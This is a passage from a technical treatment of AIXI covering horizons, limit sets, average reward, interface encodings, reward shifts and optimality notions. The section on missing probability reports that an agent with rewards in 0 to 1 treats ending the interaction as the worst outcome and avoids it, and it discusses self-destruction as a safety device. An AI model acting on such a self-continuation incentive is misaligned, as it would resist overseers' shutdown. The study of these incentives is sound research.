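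An agent that doesn't know which machine is better can play $A$ throughout and earn $0.6m$, or try $B$ once and then play the better machine. The second plan earns $m$ with probability 0.2 and $0.6(m-1)$ with probability 0.8, so its expected value is $0.68m-0.48$, which exceeds $0.6m$ when $m > 6$. The limit exists in this small mixture, but the proof for independent episodes no longer applies.

The universal mixture $\xi$ is not forgetful, whichever universal machine defines it. Consider two environments with a lever. Leaving the lever alone always gives reward 0, and pulling it always gives reward 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. In the first environment, the bound on the total prediction error implies that only finitely many of $\xi$'s predictions are off by more than 0.1, however the agent acts.

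So the first environment must have some early history after which the prediction for the lever stays within 0.1 of the truth as long as the agent doesn't pull it. Otherwise the agent could wait until the prediction was bad, pull the lever then, and repeat this forever, which would produce infinitely many bad predictions. The second environment must also have such a history, and the agent can wait longer in the shorter history to make the two equally long.

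Suppose the agent waits forever after each early history. From then on, its actions and percepts are the same in both cases. Yet however long it has waited, $\xi$ assigns a probability of at least 0.9 to the lever yielding reward after the first history, and at most 0.1 after the second. The early cycles therefore always affect $\xi$'s predictions, which means $\xi$ is not forgetful. Since all Markov environments and all environments with independent episodes are forgetful, $\xi$ belongs to neither class.

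If we treat the complete history as the current state, $\xi$ is a Markov environment. But the theorems about finite ergodic environments don't apply to it, because it has infinitely many states and, as Hutter points out for states defined this way, none ever occurs twice.

### Heaven, hell and stakes that grow with the horizon

The heaven and hell example shows the effect an irreversible action can have. The first action decides whether every reward is 1 or 0. The example has two environments, $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and in $\mu_i$ the agent reaches heaven by taking $i$ as its first action.

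Both environments are Markov, because the latest reward shows where the agent is. Predicting the next reward therefore doesn't require remembering the first action, so the environments are also forgetful. But they are not ergodic, because no policy can get from hell to heaven. The mixture $\xi$ contains $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, so AIXI must consider that its first action may matter forever.

The limit can exist even when actions have permanent consequences. An agent that knows it is in $\mu_1$ takes action 1 for every $m$. An agent that considers only these two environments, with weights $w_0$ and $w_1$, compares $w_0m$ with $w_1m$, so its choice does not depend on $m$.

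When $m$ is large, permanent consequences make ordinary considerations irrelevant. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that action 0 brings 0.5 in this cycle, that action 1 brings 0.4, and that the choice has no later effects. It gives the remaining 0.1% to an environment in which action 1 leads to heaven and action 0 to hell. Action 0 gains $0.999\cdot0.1=0.0999$ in expected reward from the first possibility, while action 1 gains $0.001m$ from the second, which is larger once $m$ reaches 100. If the second environment were a million times less probable, the agent would still switch to action 1, but at a horizon about a million times as long.

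As $m$ goes to infinity, environments where the current action has a bounded effect on total reward lose influence relative to those where the effect grows in proportion to $m$. If different environments of the second kind favour different actions at different horizons, the agent's choice may keep changing as $m$ grows.

### A universal mixture for which the first action never settles

For example, suppose an environment $\beta$ divides time into blocks of lengths 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, and the first action determines which blocks give reward. After action 0, every cycle in the odd-numbered blocks gives reward 1, and every cycle in the even-numbered blocks gives 0. After action 1, these rewards are swapped. Later actions have no effect.

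At the ends of the first five blocks, the total rewards are:

| Last counted cycle $m$ | Total after first action 0 | Total after first action 1 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Action 0, by 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | Action 1, by 3 |
| 21 | 17 | 4 | Action 0, by 13 |
| 85 | 17 | 68 | Action 1, by 51 |
| 341 | 273 | 68 | Action 0, by 205 |

Each block is long enough to reverse the lead from the earlier blocks. The block of length $4^j$ ($j=0,1,2,\dots$) ends at cycle $m=(4^{j+1}-1)/3$. The leader is then ahead by $(4^{j+1}+(-1)^j)/5$, which is at least $0.6m$.

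The environment $\beta$ is computable, so by the mixing lemma

$$\xi' := 0.9\,\beta+0.1\,\xi$$

is a universal mixture. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than $m$ or less than 0 under $\xi$. At the end of a block, $\beta$ therefore contributes at least $0.9\cdot0.6m=0.54m$ in favour of its leading action, and $\xi$ can contribute at most $0.1m$ against it. The leading action wins by at least $0.44m$. The best first action is 0 for $m=1,21,341,\ldots$ and 1 for $m=5,85,1365,\ldots$, so it has no limit.

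Choosing an enormous $m$ doesn't help this agent. It starts with action 0 for Hutter's example of $m=2^{2^{16}}$, but with action 1 if the horizon is four times as long. In both cases, unlike in the example with $S$, $P$ and $Q$, the wrong first action would lose the agent a large share of the reward it expects over its whole life.

A machine that produces such a mixture can be close to an ordinary one. Let $U'$ read two bits, run the rest of the program on $U$ if both are 0, and run $\beta$ otherwise. Then $\beta$ has at least three quarters of the weight. This is enough, because $0.75\cdot0.6m=0.45m$ is more than the $0.25m$ that the rest can contribute. Programs for $U$ need only two extra bits on $U'$, and a compiler in the other direction mainly needs to describe $U$ and the simple rule for the blocks. A limit on compiler length therefore wouldn't exclude $U'$.

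The construction affects only the first action, because $\beta$ does not depend on later ones. To get the same effect after some other history, one can use an environment that first reproduces that history and then starts the blocks.

These results do not show what happens on a natural machine, where $\beta$ has only a small weight. That depends on how $D(m)/m$ behaves as $m$ grows. Each environment in which the first action leads to heaven or hell shifts $D(m)/m$ up or down by a fixed amount, while environments like $\beta$ make it swing. The first action stops changing as $m$ grows if the fixed contributions favour one action by more than the swings can offset, but it may keep changing if they nearly cancel. Both kinds of environment have versions with the two actions exchanged, so the result depends on small differences between program lengths, which vary with the machine.

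### Hutter's limit set and the agent that never takes a holiday

Hutter suggests a definition that always yields some action, even when the limit doesn't exist. For each $m$, collect all the actions that the agent would take with horizon $m$ or any longer one:

$$\mathcal{A}^{(m)} := \{\,a^{(m')} : m'\ge m\,\},$$

where $a^{(m')}$ is the action for horizon $m'$. As $m$ grows, these sets can only lose members. They are finite and never empty, so at least one action belongs to all of them. The limit set is the set of these actions, each of which the agent would take for infinitely many horizons. The agent with an infinite horizon may take any action in the limit set, for example the alphabetically first. If the set has only one member, that member is the ordinary limit.

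For $\xi'$, the limit set at the start is $\{0,1\}$. Each action is optimal for infinitely many horizons and far from optimal for infinitely many others, so the definition favors neither, and the choice depends only on the alphabetical rule.

Hutter found a worse problem, which can arise even if the limit set has only one member. Suppose an agent that works for $s$ days in a row may then take $s^2$ days of holiday. Each day of work gives reward 0, and each day of earned holiday gives reward 1. An agent that lives for 110 days does best to work for the first ten and rest for the other hundred, earning 100. Repeatedly working for two days and resting for four would earn only 72.

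The optimal number of working days grows with the agent's lifetime. An agent that lives for 1,001,000 days works for the first 1,000 and rests for the remaining million. Working on day $k$ is optimal whenever the lifetime $m$ is at least $k^2+k$ days. Work is therefore optimal on each day for every large enough $m$, so it is the only action in the limit set. An agent with an infinite horizon works every day and never gets a reward, which is the worst possible result.

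This environment is farsighted, since the limit exists on each day, but no single horizon justifies all the actions. Work on day 10 and work on day 1,000 belong to different plans, each with a long holiday, and the agent never reaches either holiday. In the earlier stopping problem, an agent with a moving window put off its reward forever for much the same reason.

A horizon that grows with the agent's age can produce the same behaviour. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* warns that a horizon such as $m_k=k^2$ can perform very poorly, and the holiday example shows how. On day 10, an agent with this horizon counts rewards up to day 100. If it has worked for nine days, it can rest for the next 81 days, work for three more and then rest for the last seven, earning 88. If it also works on day 10, it can rest for all the remaining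 90 days, earning 90, so it works. On day 11 its horizon moves to day 121, and another day of work again looks better. The same happens every day after that, so the agent never rests.

With $m_k=2k$, the agent would take its first holiday by day 3. A discount with a finite sum also prevents endless work, because an optimal policy then exists, and a policy that earns nothing can't be optimal when other policies earn something.

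AI$\mu$ also works forever, even though it knows the rule from the start, so ignorance of the rule doesn't explain the failure. Hutter expects AIXI to discover the rule and then behave in the same way, but he says only that it "(probably) fails". This caution is justified, because an agent that rests too early on day $k$ can start a new run of work the next day, and so loses only about $k$ days of reward over a very long life. In the limit, even a very improbable environment with heaven and hell in it outweighs a loss of that size. An agent that is nearly certain of the holiday rule might therefore still choose its action because of such an environment instead.

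### Average reward

One could also judge a policy by its average reward per cycle,

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\frac{r_1+\cdots+r_m}{m}.$$

In the holiday example, this works much better than taking the limit of the actions. An agent can work for one day and rest for one, work for two and rest for four, work for three and rest for nine, and so on. After ten rounds it has rested on 385 of 440 days, so its average is 0.875. After a hundred rounds the average is about 0.985, and it tends to 1, the highest possible value. The agent that always works has an average of 0.

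But the average doesn't determine what an agent should do now. As Hutter notes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, no finite initial part of a reward sequence affects its average in the limit. An agent could waste a million cycles, start on the sequence of holidays above, and still have an average of 1. In environments from which the agent can recover, every current action is therefore equally good, and actions differ in value only when their consequences are permanent, as in heaven and hell.

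One can choose between current actions by taking the limit of $D(m)$, the difference between their total rewards. In the earlier example of the training course that doubles an agent's pay, starting today or a year from now gives the same average reward, but starting one cycle later lowers the total by 0.5. Hutter calls this limit the differential gain. He accepts an infinite value, since plus infinity still shows which action is better, but objects that the limit may not exist at all, so the original problem returns in a slightly different form. In $\beta$, for instance, $D(m)$ is unbounded both above and below.

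The average reward may also have no limit. In $\beta$, it keeps swinging between about 0.2 and 0.8 after either first action. Hutter shows when discounting can fix this, provided the discount weights never increase. If the effective horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted value converges whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to age, the average converges whenever the discounted value does.

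For power-law discounts, whose effective horizon grows in proportion to age, either both limits exist or neither does. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the discounted values of the two reward sequences in $\beta$ therefore keep oscillating, again between about 0.2 and 0.8. With weights close to $1/(t\ln^2 t)$, the effective horizon grows roughly as the square of the agent's age, so it covers more and more blocks. Both values then tend to 1/2, and an old agent that still had to choose between the two sequences would be almost indifferent.

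Letting a geometric discount factor $\gamma$ tend to 1 is another way to reach an infinite horizon. In Markov environments with finitely many situations and actions, some policy is optimal for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1, and it also has the best average reward. In the example with $S$, $P$ and $Q$, action 1 is optimal in $S$ for every $\gamma$ above 2/3, although the undiscounted choice alternates forever.

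The method fails in $\beta$. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, dividing $1-\gamma$ by four makes the agent look about four times as far ahead. This shifts its focus to the next block and makes the other first action better, so the best first action keeps changing as $\gamma$ tends to 1.

### Hutter's conjecture

In 2003, Hutter was unsure whether the horizon would be a central problem for AIXI or would matter little once it was large and easy to describe. He supposed, without proving it, that AIXI with $m\to\infty$ behaves correctly if the true environment $\mu$ is "weakly separable". This condition applies to $\mu$ and doesn't require $\xi$ itself to belong to a well-behaved class.

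Hutter never defined "weakly separable" exactly. He uses it loosely for the broader classes on his list, including forgetful and farsighted environments, and contrasts them with "strongly separable" ones, such as those with independent episodes. Farsightedness alone can't be enough, because the holiday environment is farsighted and even the informed agent fails there. Hutter suggests that this environment may violate one of the other conditions, since work done long ago can determine today's reward. To make the conjecture precise, one would have to state which conditions $\mu$ must meet.

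It would also have to restrict the universal machine. The earlier agent receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess about an endless sequence of 1s. This is sequence prediction, one of the simplest tasks on Hutter's list. We can give the agent a dogmatic prior for the policy $\pi$ that guesses 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on, with $\varepsilon = w_\mu/6$, where $w_\mu$ is the weight that $\xi$ gives to the true environment.

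After any history that $\pi$ produces, $\xi$ gives the true environment a weight of at least $w_\mu$. With $n$ cycles left, following $\pi$ is therefore worth at least $w_\mu(n/3-1)$. Deviating is worth less than $\varepsilon n=w_\mu n/6$, because the hostile environment gives no reward after a deviation. Following $\pi$ is therefore better whenever more than six cycles remain. In every cycle, the agent's action settles on the one that $\pi$ prescribes as $m$ goes to infinity, so the limit exists, but the agent guesses wrongly two thirds of the time forever.

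The conjecture is therefore false if it is meant to hold for every universal machine. It could still be true for natural machines, but proving that would require definitions of both "natural machine" and "weak separability".

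## What the choice of actions, observations and rewards changes

After choosing a universal machine and a horizon, a designer still has to choose which symbols the agent and its environment exchange. Deciding what each symbol does has the same effect as choosing a machine, and AIXI also depends on the choice of rewards in a separate way. Hutter, however, expected the choice of symbols to cause no bias if the sets were large and simple to describe.

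### Finite and infinite spaces

The AIXI formula takes maxima over actions and averages over percepts, and both operations can fail when the spaces are infinite. Suppose the actions are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action $n$ brings reward $1-1/n$. As in the earlier button example, the next action is always better, so no action is best. The agent could settle for any action within 0.01 of the supremum, but every action from 100 onwards qualifies, so the formula no longer determines which to take.

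Expected reward can be infinite if rewards have no upper bound. For example, an environment could ignore the agent and give reward $2^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$, for $n=1,2,3,\ldots$ Each $n$ adds 1 to the expected reward, so the sum is infinite. For any history that is possible under $\xi$, some computable environment produces that history and then gives rewards this way. Every action therefore has infinite value under $\xi$, whichever universal machine defines it, and AIXI cannot use value to choose between them.

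An infinite set of observations causes fewer problems than an infinite set of actions. Hutter points out that bounded rewards alone ensure that the averages exist. If the horizon and the set of actions are finite, the maxima exist too. So the infinite action set is the main problem with his remark, in the 2009 list of open problems, that countably infinite spaces would be rich enough for every task. In the same list, Hutter also proposed sending complex symbols bit by bit. If this always gave an equivalent agent, the size of the spaces wouldn't matter.

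### Sending actions bit by bit

If an agent has 256 actions, a designer can give each action an eight-bit code and let the agent choose one bit at a time. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed and Hutter, 2020) does this with a layer between the agent and the environment. After each of the first seven bits, the layer returns a copy of the last observation and a reward of 0. After the eighth, it passes the complete action to the environment and returns the environment's observation and reward. If the number of actions isn't a power of two, some actions get more than one code.

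One old cycle now takes eight steps, so the designer has to adjust the horizon:

| | 256 actions | Binary actions |
|---|---|---|
| Options at each choice | 256 | 2 |
| Fixed horizon | 100 cycles | 800 steps |
| Discount factor | 0.99 per cycle | $0.99^{1/8}\approx0.99874$ per step |
| Effective horizon at 1 per cent | 459 cycles | 3,666 steps |

A designer who forgets the adjustment gets a different agent. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per cycle, the agent in the earlier training example takes the course, because a reward 1,000 cycles away keeps 90% of its weight. If the same factor applies to every binary step, that reward keeps only $0.9999^{8000}\approx45\%$ of its weight. This is less than the half needed to make the course worthwhile, so the agent stays in its job. Power-law weights $t^{-\beta}$ need no adjustment, because $(8t)^{-\beta}$ is a fixed multiple of $t^{-\beta}$.

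When the agent knows the environment, the encoding preserves its choices. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the best value the agent can get by taking action $a$ after history $h$, and let $\lambda$ be the discount factor per step. Majeed and Hutter show that the value of choosing $x_i$ as the $i$-th bit, after $x_1\ldots x_{i-1}$, is

$$\lambda^{8-i}\,\max\{\,Q(h,a) : \text{the code of } a \text{ begins with } x_1\ldots x_i\,\}.$$

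With four actions, for example, the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11 might have values 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. For the first bit, the agent compares 0.9 with 0.7, both multiplied by $\lambda$, and chooses 0. For the second, it compares 0.5 with 0.9 and chooses 1. It therefore takes action 01, the same action as an agent that compares all four values at once.

A policy that is slightly suboptimal in the binary environment falls short by almost the same amount in the original one. With 256 actions, a policy within 0.0099 of the best value in the binary environment is within 0.01 of the best value in the original. Brute-force planning gets no easier, because there are $256^{100}=2^{800}$ action sequences either way.

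Majeed and Hutter had a practical reason for splitting up actions. An agent that can't store every history separately may group histories into states. Hutter's earlier method, extreme state aggregation, puts two histories in the same state if each action has nearly the same value after both. For rewards between 0 and 1, it needs at most

$$\left(\frac{2}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}\right)^{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

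states to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value, however complicated the environment is. For 256 actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is about $10^{2125}$. Binary actions reduce the exponent from 256 to 2, and although the higher discount factor takes back some of the gain, Majeed and Hutter's bound is only about $2\times10^{22}$. This helps agents that rely on such states, but AIXI itself always uses the complete history.

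### Binary actions under the universal mixture

*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) examines two ways to give AIXI binary actions.

One way is to translate the mixture $\xi$ itself. The translated mixture $\breve\xi$ gives each translated history the same probability that $\xi$ gave the original, so the agent's choices stay the same, apart from ties. But $\breve\xi$ is not a universal mixture for binary actions, because it assigns probability 1 to nothing happening during the first seven steps of each cycle. This rules out every environment that reacts to single bits.

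The other way is to start again with a universal mixture $\xi_2$ of all environments with binary actions, which would mean running AIXI itself on the binary interface. Catt proves that $\xi_2$ dominates every environment of the original interface, so its predictions converge along the history the agent produces, but as before, dominance doesn't determine the actions.

Suppose $\xi_2$ gives 70% of its weight to the translated environments, under which starting with bit 0 leads to an action worth 0.9 and starting with bit 1 leads to one worth 0.7. It gives the other 30% to an environment in which the single bit 1 is worth 1 and bit 0 is worth nothing. Bit 0 is then worth $0.7\cdot0.9=0.63$ and bit 1 is worth $0.7\cdot0.7+0.3=0.79$, so the agent starts with bit 1. The agent will soon learn that the steps it takes between real percepts bring no reward, but it may never learn this about bits it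 avoids.

A suitable universal machine can make the difference as small as one likes. By the mixing lemma,

$$\xi' := (1-\delta)\,\breve\xi+\delta\,\xi_2$$

is a universal mixture for binary actions. If one looks at $\xi_2$ only after every eighth step, it is a lower semicomputable environment for the original 256 actions, so $\xi$ is at least some fixed multiple $c$ of it on every history. The posterior odds of $\xi_2$ against $\breve\xi$ therefore never exceed $\delta/((1-\delta)c)$, which becomes tiny for small enough $\delta$. With such a machine, the binary agent differs from the original one only where two choices have nearly the same value.

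Hutter is therefore right that binary actions can carry out any policy. But his argument doesn't show that AIXI will choose the same policy on both interfaces, which depends on the universal machine used for each.

### Encoding rewards in bits

Rewards are harder to send bit by bit, because the agent adds up the bits. Catt gives the example of the binary numbers 100 and 011, which are 4 and 3. An agent that receives their digits as separate, undiscounted rewards gets a total of 1 from the larger number and 2 from the smaller.

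Halving the weight from one bit to the next corrects this. Catt proves that the halving preserves the value of every policy that ignores the meaningless actions taken while the bits arrive. But the resulting discount is irregular, because the last bit of one reward may count for less than the first bit of the next.

Alternatively, the environment can replace a reward of 0.6 by 1 with probability 0.6 and by 0 otherwise, which keeps the expected reward the same. Catt shows that binary rewards can represent the values exactly in the large class of environments where future percepts don't depend on past rewards, provided the policy ignores past rewards too. This class includes all Markov environments, even those whose state the agent can't fully observe.

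In general, one bit is not enough. In Catt's counterexample, the first reward is 0, 1/2 or 1, and the average reward afterwards is 1, 2/3 or 1/3 respectively. A single bit has only two values, so the agent can't use it to distinguish all three futures.

Catt also proves dominance results for mixtures with binary rewards and concludes that the choice of reward space doesn't affect the agent's performance in the limit. Dominance supports this conclusion for predictions, but not for the performance of an agent that may never try the better action. Replacing fixed rewards with coin tosses also slows learning. An agent that plays a slot machine with a constant payout of 0.6 knows the payout after one play. If the machine instead pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, the average after a hundred plays still has a standard error of about 0.05.

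### Renaming symbols

Even when the sets stay the same, the designer has to decide what each symbol does. Suppose a robot's designer wires action 0 to turn it left and action 1 to turn it right. In the two-cycle toy mixture, action 1 was worth 3/4 and action 0 was worth 5/8, so this robot first turns right. If a second designer swaps the wires and keeps the same machine $U$, the agent still begins with action 1, but the robot turns left.

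A change of universal machine has exactly the same effect. Let $\sigma$ be a computable renaming of the actions, and define

$$U_\sigma(q,\,a_{1:m}) := U(q,\;\sigma(a_1)\ldots\sigma(a_m)).$$

The machine $U_\sigma$ is universal because, for every environment, $U$ has a program for the version with the renaming undone. Its mixture satisfies $\xi_\sigma(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,\sigma(a_1)\ldots\sigma(a_m))$. If $\sigma$ swaps 0 and 1, action 0 is worth 3/4 under $\xi_\sigma$. A robot with the original wires and the machine $U_\sigma$ therefore turns left, just like the robot with swapped wires and the machine $U$. The same argument works for renamed observations.

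So the interface and the universal machine are not separate parameters. Any proof that AIXI doesn't depend on the meaning of its symbols would also show that switching between machines that differ by a renaming doesn't affect it, but the toy mixture shows that such a switch can reverse a decision. Even if the designers agreed on one natural machine, they would still have to agree on the wiring to determine what the robot does.

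A renaming that swaps two actions adds only a few bits to the compiler between $U$ and $U_\sigma$, but an arbitrary renaming of 256 actions takes about 1,684 bits to describe. Requiring short compilers would therefore exclude most renamings of a large action set, but not the swap in the example.

Alexander and Hutter define symmetry between reward and punishment as a property that a machine has only relative to a particular encoding of the interaction. They also suggest that one could measure skill at chess with a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. A designer can get much the same effect through the interface, by making the actions legal chess moves instead of movements of a robot arm.

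### What a generic interface costs

One could avoid tailoring the interface to each task by always using the same large one. Hutter imagined an agent that receives camera images and draws pictures on a monitor. He notes that to learn tic-tac-toe through this interface, the agent must also learn to see and draw. Almost none of the pictures it could draw is a recognisable move, whereas an interface made for the game needs only nine actions, one for each square.

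The extra loss may be moderate for prediction. If the part of the program that handles images takes 10,000 bits, the bound on the total squared error rises by about 6,900. The extra loss can be far greater when the agent has to find the right action.

Hutter shows this with a class of environments in which exactly one of $N$ actions is correct. The correct action always gives reward 1, and all others give 0. An agent that doesn't know which is correct can only try them one after another. Whatever order it follows, the correct action may be the last, so any deterministic agent makes $N-1$ errors in at least one of these environments.

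With 256 actions, that means up to 255 errors. A predictor that guesses an eight-bit code one bit at a time, and sees the true bit after each guess, makes at most eight errors. Identifying the environment takes about eight bits in both cases, but a wrong guess reveals one bit of the code, while a wrong action rules out only one of the 256 possibilities. An error bound that depends only on the complexity of the environment must therefore grow like $2^{K(\mu)}$ here, not like $K(\mu)$.

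Sending each action as eight bits doesn't help, because the agent learns nothing until it completes a code. It may try 255 wrong codes, which takes 2,040 binary steps. Eight steps would be enough if the environment gave feedback on each bit, but that would be a different environment. With infinitely many actions, no finite number of trials would be enough for every environment in the class.

Hutter doesn't regard this as a defect of AIXI, since no unbiased agent could do better. The agent's preference for simple actions affects only the order of its trials. That order depends on the machine and the wiring, so changing the wiring alone may move the correct action from first to last.

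Hutter also points out that if the percepts contain enough information about the environment, only the complexity that remains after the agent has seen them matters. For example, a camera image of a sign that points to the correct button could reduce 255 errors to very few. A generic interface therefore works best when the environment also provides instruction. For games that an agent can't learn from wins and losses alone, Hutter suggests rewarding good moves during the game.

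### Adding a constant to every reward

Rewards differ from other symbols because the formula uses their numerical values. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes AIXI's choices. In ordinary decision theory, adding a constant $c$ to every reward doesn't change choices either, because every policy collects it equally often.

For semimeasures this is no longer true. Let $p_t^\pi$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ still receives a percept in cycle $t$, and $\gamma_t$ the discount weight of that cycle. Adding $c$ to every reward changes the value of the policy from $V^\pi$ to

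$$V^\pi+c\sum_t\gamma_t\,p_t^\pi .$$

If no probability is missing, every $p_t^\pi$ is 1 and the second term is the same for all policies. Otherwise, a positive constant favours policies that keep the interaction going, and a negative one favours policies that end it.

In the earlier example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 safely brings reward 1, while action 2 brings reward 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. Adding $c$ to every reward changes the actions' values from 1 and 2/3 to $1+c$ and $(2+c)/3$. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that the possible rewards are 0 and 1, the values become 0 and 1/3, and the agent switches to the risky action even though no reward is negative.

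*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) explains the effect by interpreting missing probability as the agent's death. The paper adds a new percept with reward 0, which receives the missing probability and repeats forever once it has occurred. This turns the semimeasure into a probability measure, and every policy keeps its value because the new terms are all zero. Missing probability therefore acts like a reward of 0 forever, and this reward stays at 0 when a designer shifts the others.

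If rewards are non-negative, an informed agent provably never takes an action that is certain to end the interaction, provided that some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Ending the interaction, or death, is therefore the worst possible outcome when rewards range from 0 to 1, as is usual, and the best when they range from −1 to 0.

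Ordinary scoring rules can have this effect. Hutter's 2009 paper mentions a chess player that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A player that is sure to lose does better if the interaction stops before the game ends. Scores of 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss remove this incentive. If games had a fixed length and the environment never stopped responding, the two scales would lead to the same play.

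AIXI has to estimate its chance of death, and surviving makes it more confident that it is safe. Suppose every cycle carries a 1% risk of ending the interaction. The probability of surviving 300 cycles is then $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$ in the true environment, but 1 in an otherwise identical environment without the risk. Surviving that long therefore shifts the agent's odds towards the safe environment by a factor of about 20. The agent never observes its own death, the only event that would correct this. Martin and colleagues prove that if the agent keeps surviving, its estimate of the risk tends to zero with probability one.

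AIXI revises its initial odds only for the actions it takes. In one example, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps keeps the odds its universal machine initially gave to the outcomes of jumping. Whether it jumps can then depend on both the machine and the constant the designer has added to the rewards.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward range as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way and that giving it a safe means of self-destruction would be difficult.

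### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. The missing probability may only mean that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions. On this interpretation, the interaction continues, and the semimeasure represents a set of probability measures, each of which distributes the missing probability differently over possible continuations.

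To evaluate actions using this set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalised expected value that here equals the lowest expected value under any measure in the set. The agent therefore assumes the worst possible continuation. If rewards are non-negative and 0 is one of them, the worst continuation is reward 0 forever, so the Choquet value equals the standard one and AIXI behaves as before.

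The two interpretations can disagree when 0 is not a possible reward. In the example with rewards 1 and 2, the worst continuation is reward 1 forever. Always taking action 2 is then worth

$$\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\left(2\cdot2^{-t}+1\cdot(1-2^{-t})\right)=\tfrac43 ,$$

while always taking action 1 is still worth 1. An agent that interprets missing probability as ignorance therefore takes the risky action, and one that interprets it as death takes the safe one.

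With the Choquet integral, adding a constant to every reward again leaves the agent's choice unchanged, because the worst continuation shifts by the same amount as everything else. However, the choice can now depend on a reward that never occurs. If the designer adds 0 to the set of possible rewards and leaves the environment unchanged, the value of the risky policy falls from 4/3 to 2/3, and the agent goes back to action 1.

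The reward range also affects how well a program can approximate the values. Wyeth and Hutter show that approximating the standard value from below can fail if some rewards are negative. They also show that a program can approximate the Choquet value from below for every continuous, non-negative utility function that a program can approximate from below. These results matter for proofs that the computable agent AIXI*tl* approaches AIXI, but they don't directly improve the known results on approximating AIXI to within $\varepsilon$.

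Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. They suggest that one could instead look for a well-founded way to rescale the predictions so that no probability is missing, which would also make the constant irrelevant. Solomonoff's method, the most common one, ignores hypotheses that have stopped predicting and rescales the rest at every step. But Wyeth and Hutter see no rescaling that is clearly correct, and none that keeps the mixture lower semicomputable.

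## Which performance guarantees hold for every universal machine

AIXI's actions depend on the universal machine, the horizon and the interface, but all versions of AIXI might still share a guarantee of good performance. In his 2005 book, Hutter wrote, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." Whether he was right depends on the definition of optimality. Some definitions use the weights of a universal prior, so changing the machine can turn the best agent into one of the worst. Of the definitions without weights, some are met by every policy and the rest are not met by AIXI.

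### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property on every universal machine. AIXI has the highest average value under $\xi$, which gives every environment a positive weight. A policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher average, so no such policy exists.

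This guarantee rules out no policy, because Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose that a rival does at least as well as a policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in some environment. Then there is a history $h'$ that both can produce, after which they act differently and the rival does better. Let $k$ be the cycle in which they first differ. Leike and Hutter use the environment described earlier, which replays $h'$ and from cycle $k$ gives reward 1 forever after $\pi$'s action and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse than $\pi$ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption.

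In this environment $\pi$ outperforms the rival by $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_1$, the share of the discount weight that remains. This share is positive, since otherwise the rival could not have gained anything by acting differently. The rival therefore does worse, which contradicts the assumption. The environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to contain one history and one action.

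For example, always playing a slot machine that gives reward 0.1 is Pareto optimal even if a second machine beside it gives 0.9, because in some other environment switching to the second machine ends all reward. Such environments need only finitely many internal states, so the problem remains in much smaller classes of environments.

### The Legg-Hutter score

The Legg-Hutter score weighs the environments instead of requiring good performance in each. It is the average value that a policy obtains, with weights from a universal prior:

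$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) := \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi .$$

AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the same universal machine supplies both its prior and the weights in the score. No policy can score exactly 0 or 1, because one environment in the class always gives reward 1 and another always gives reward 0.

If the machines differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter start from the lowest-scoring policy on a given scale. This policy may be incomputable, but a finite table of enough of its early actions scores within 0.01 of the minimum. By the earlier result on imitating policies, some universal machine makes AIXI perform within 0.01 of this table in every environment. AIXI on that machine therefore scores within 0.02 of the minimum.

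One can also keep the agent fixed and change the weights on the environments used to score it. If 99% of the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99.

Conversely, every computable policy is nearly the most intelligent when intelligence is measured with some mixture. For any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a mixture $\xi'$ for which the values of AIXI and $\pi$ differ by less than $\varepsilon$ in every environment. Their average values under $\xi'$ then also differ by less than $\varepsilon$, and AIXI's average is the maximum. Leike and Hutter point out that even a policy of doing nothing can come within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum.

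*From AGI to ASI*, which uses the Legg-Hutter score to explain what it means by superintelligence, claims that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI "under this prior", but grants that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every individual environment. The same is true of every Bayesian agent under its own prior, even a dogmatic one. The report also states that AIXI must eventually outperform more specialised algorithms as a set of test tasks grows towards all computable tasks. This holds only if the weights of the tasks match AIXI's prior. The report acknowledges that the choice of machine may matter in practice, although many treat it as irrelevant in the limit.

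### Why AIXI stops exploring

Asymptotic optimality does without weights. Let $V_\mu^*(h)$ be the highest value that any policy can obtain in environment $\mu$ after history $h$. A policy $\pi$ is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, for every $\mu$ in the class,

$$V_\mu^*(h_k)-V_\mu^\pi(h_k)\;\to\;0$$

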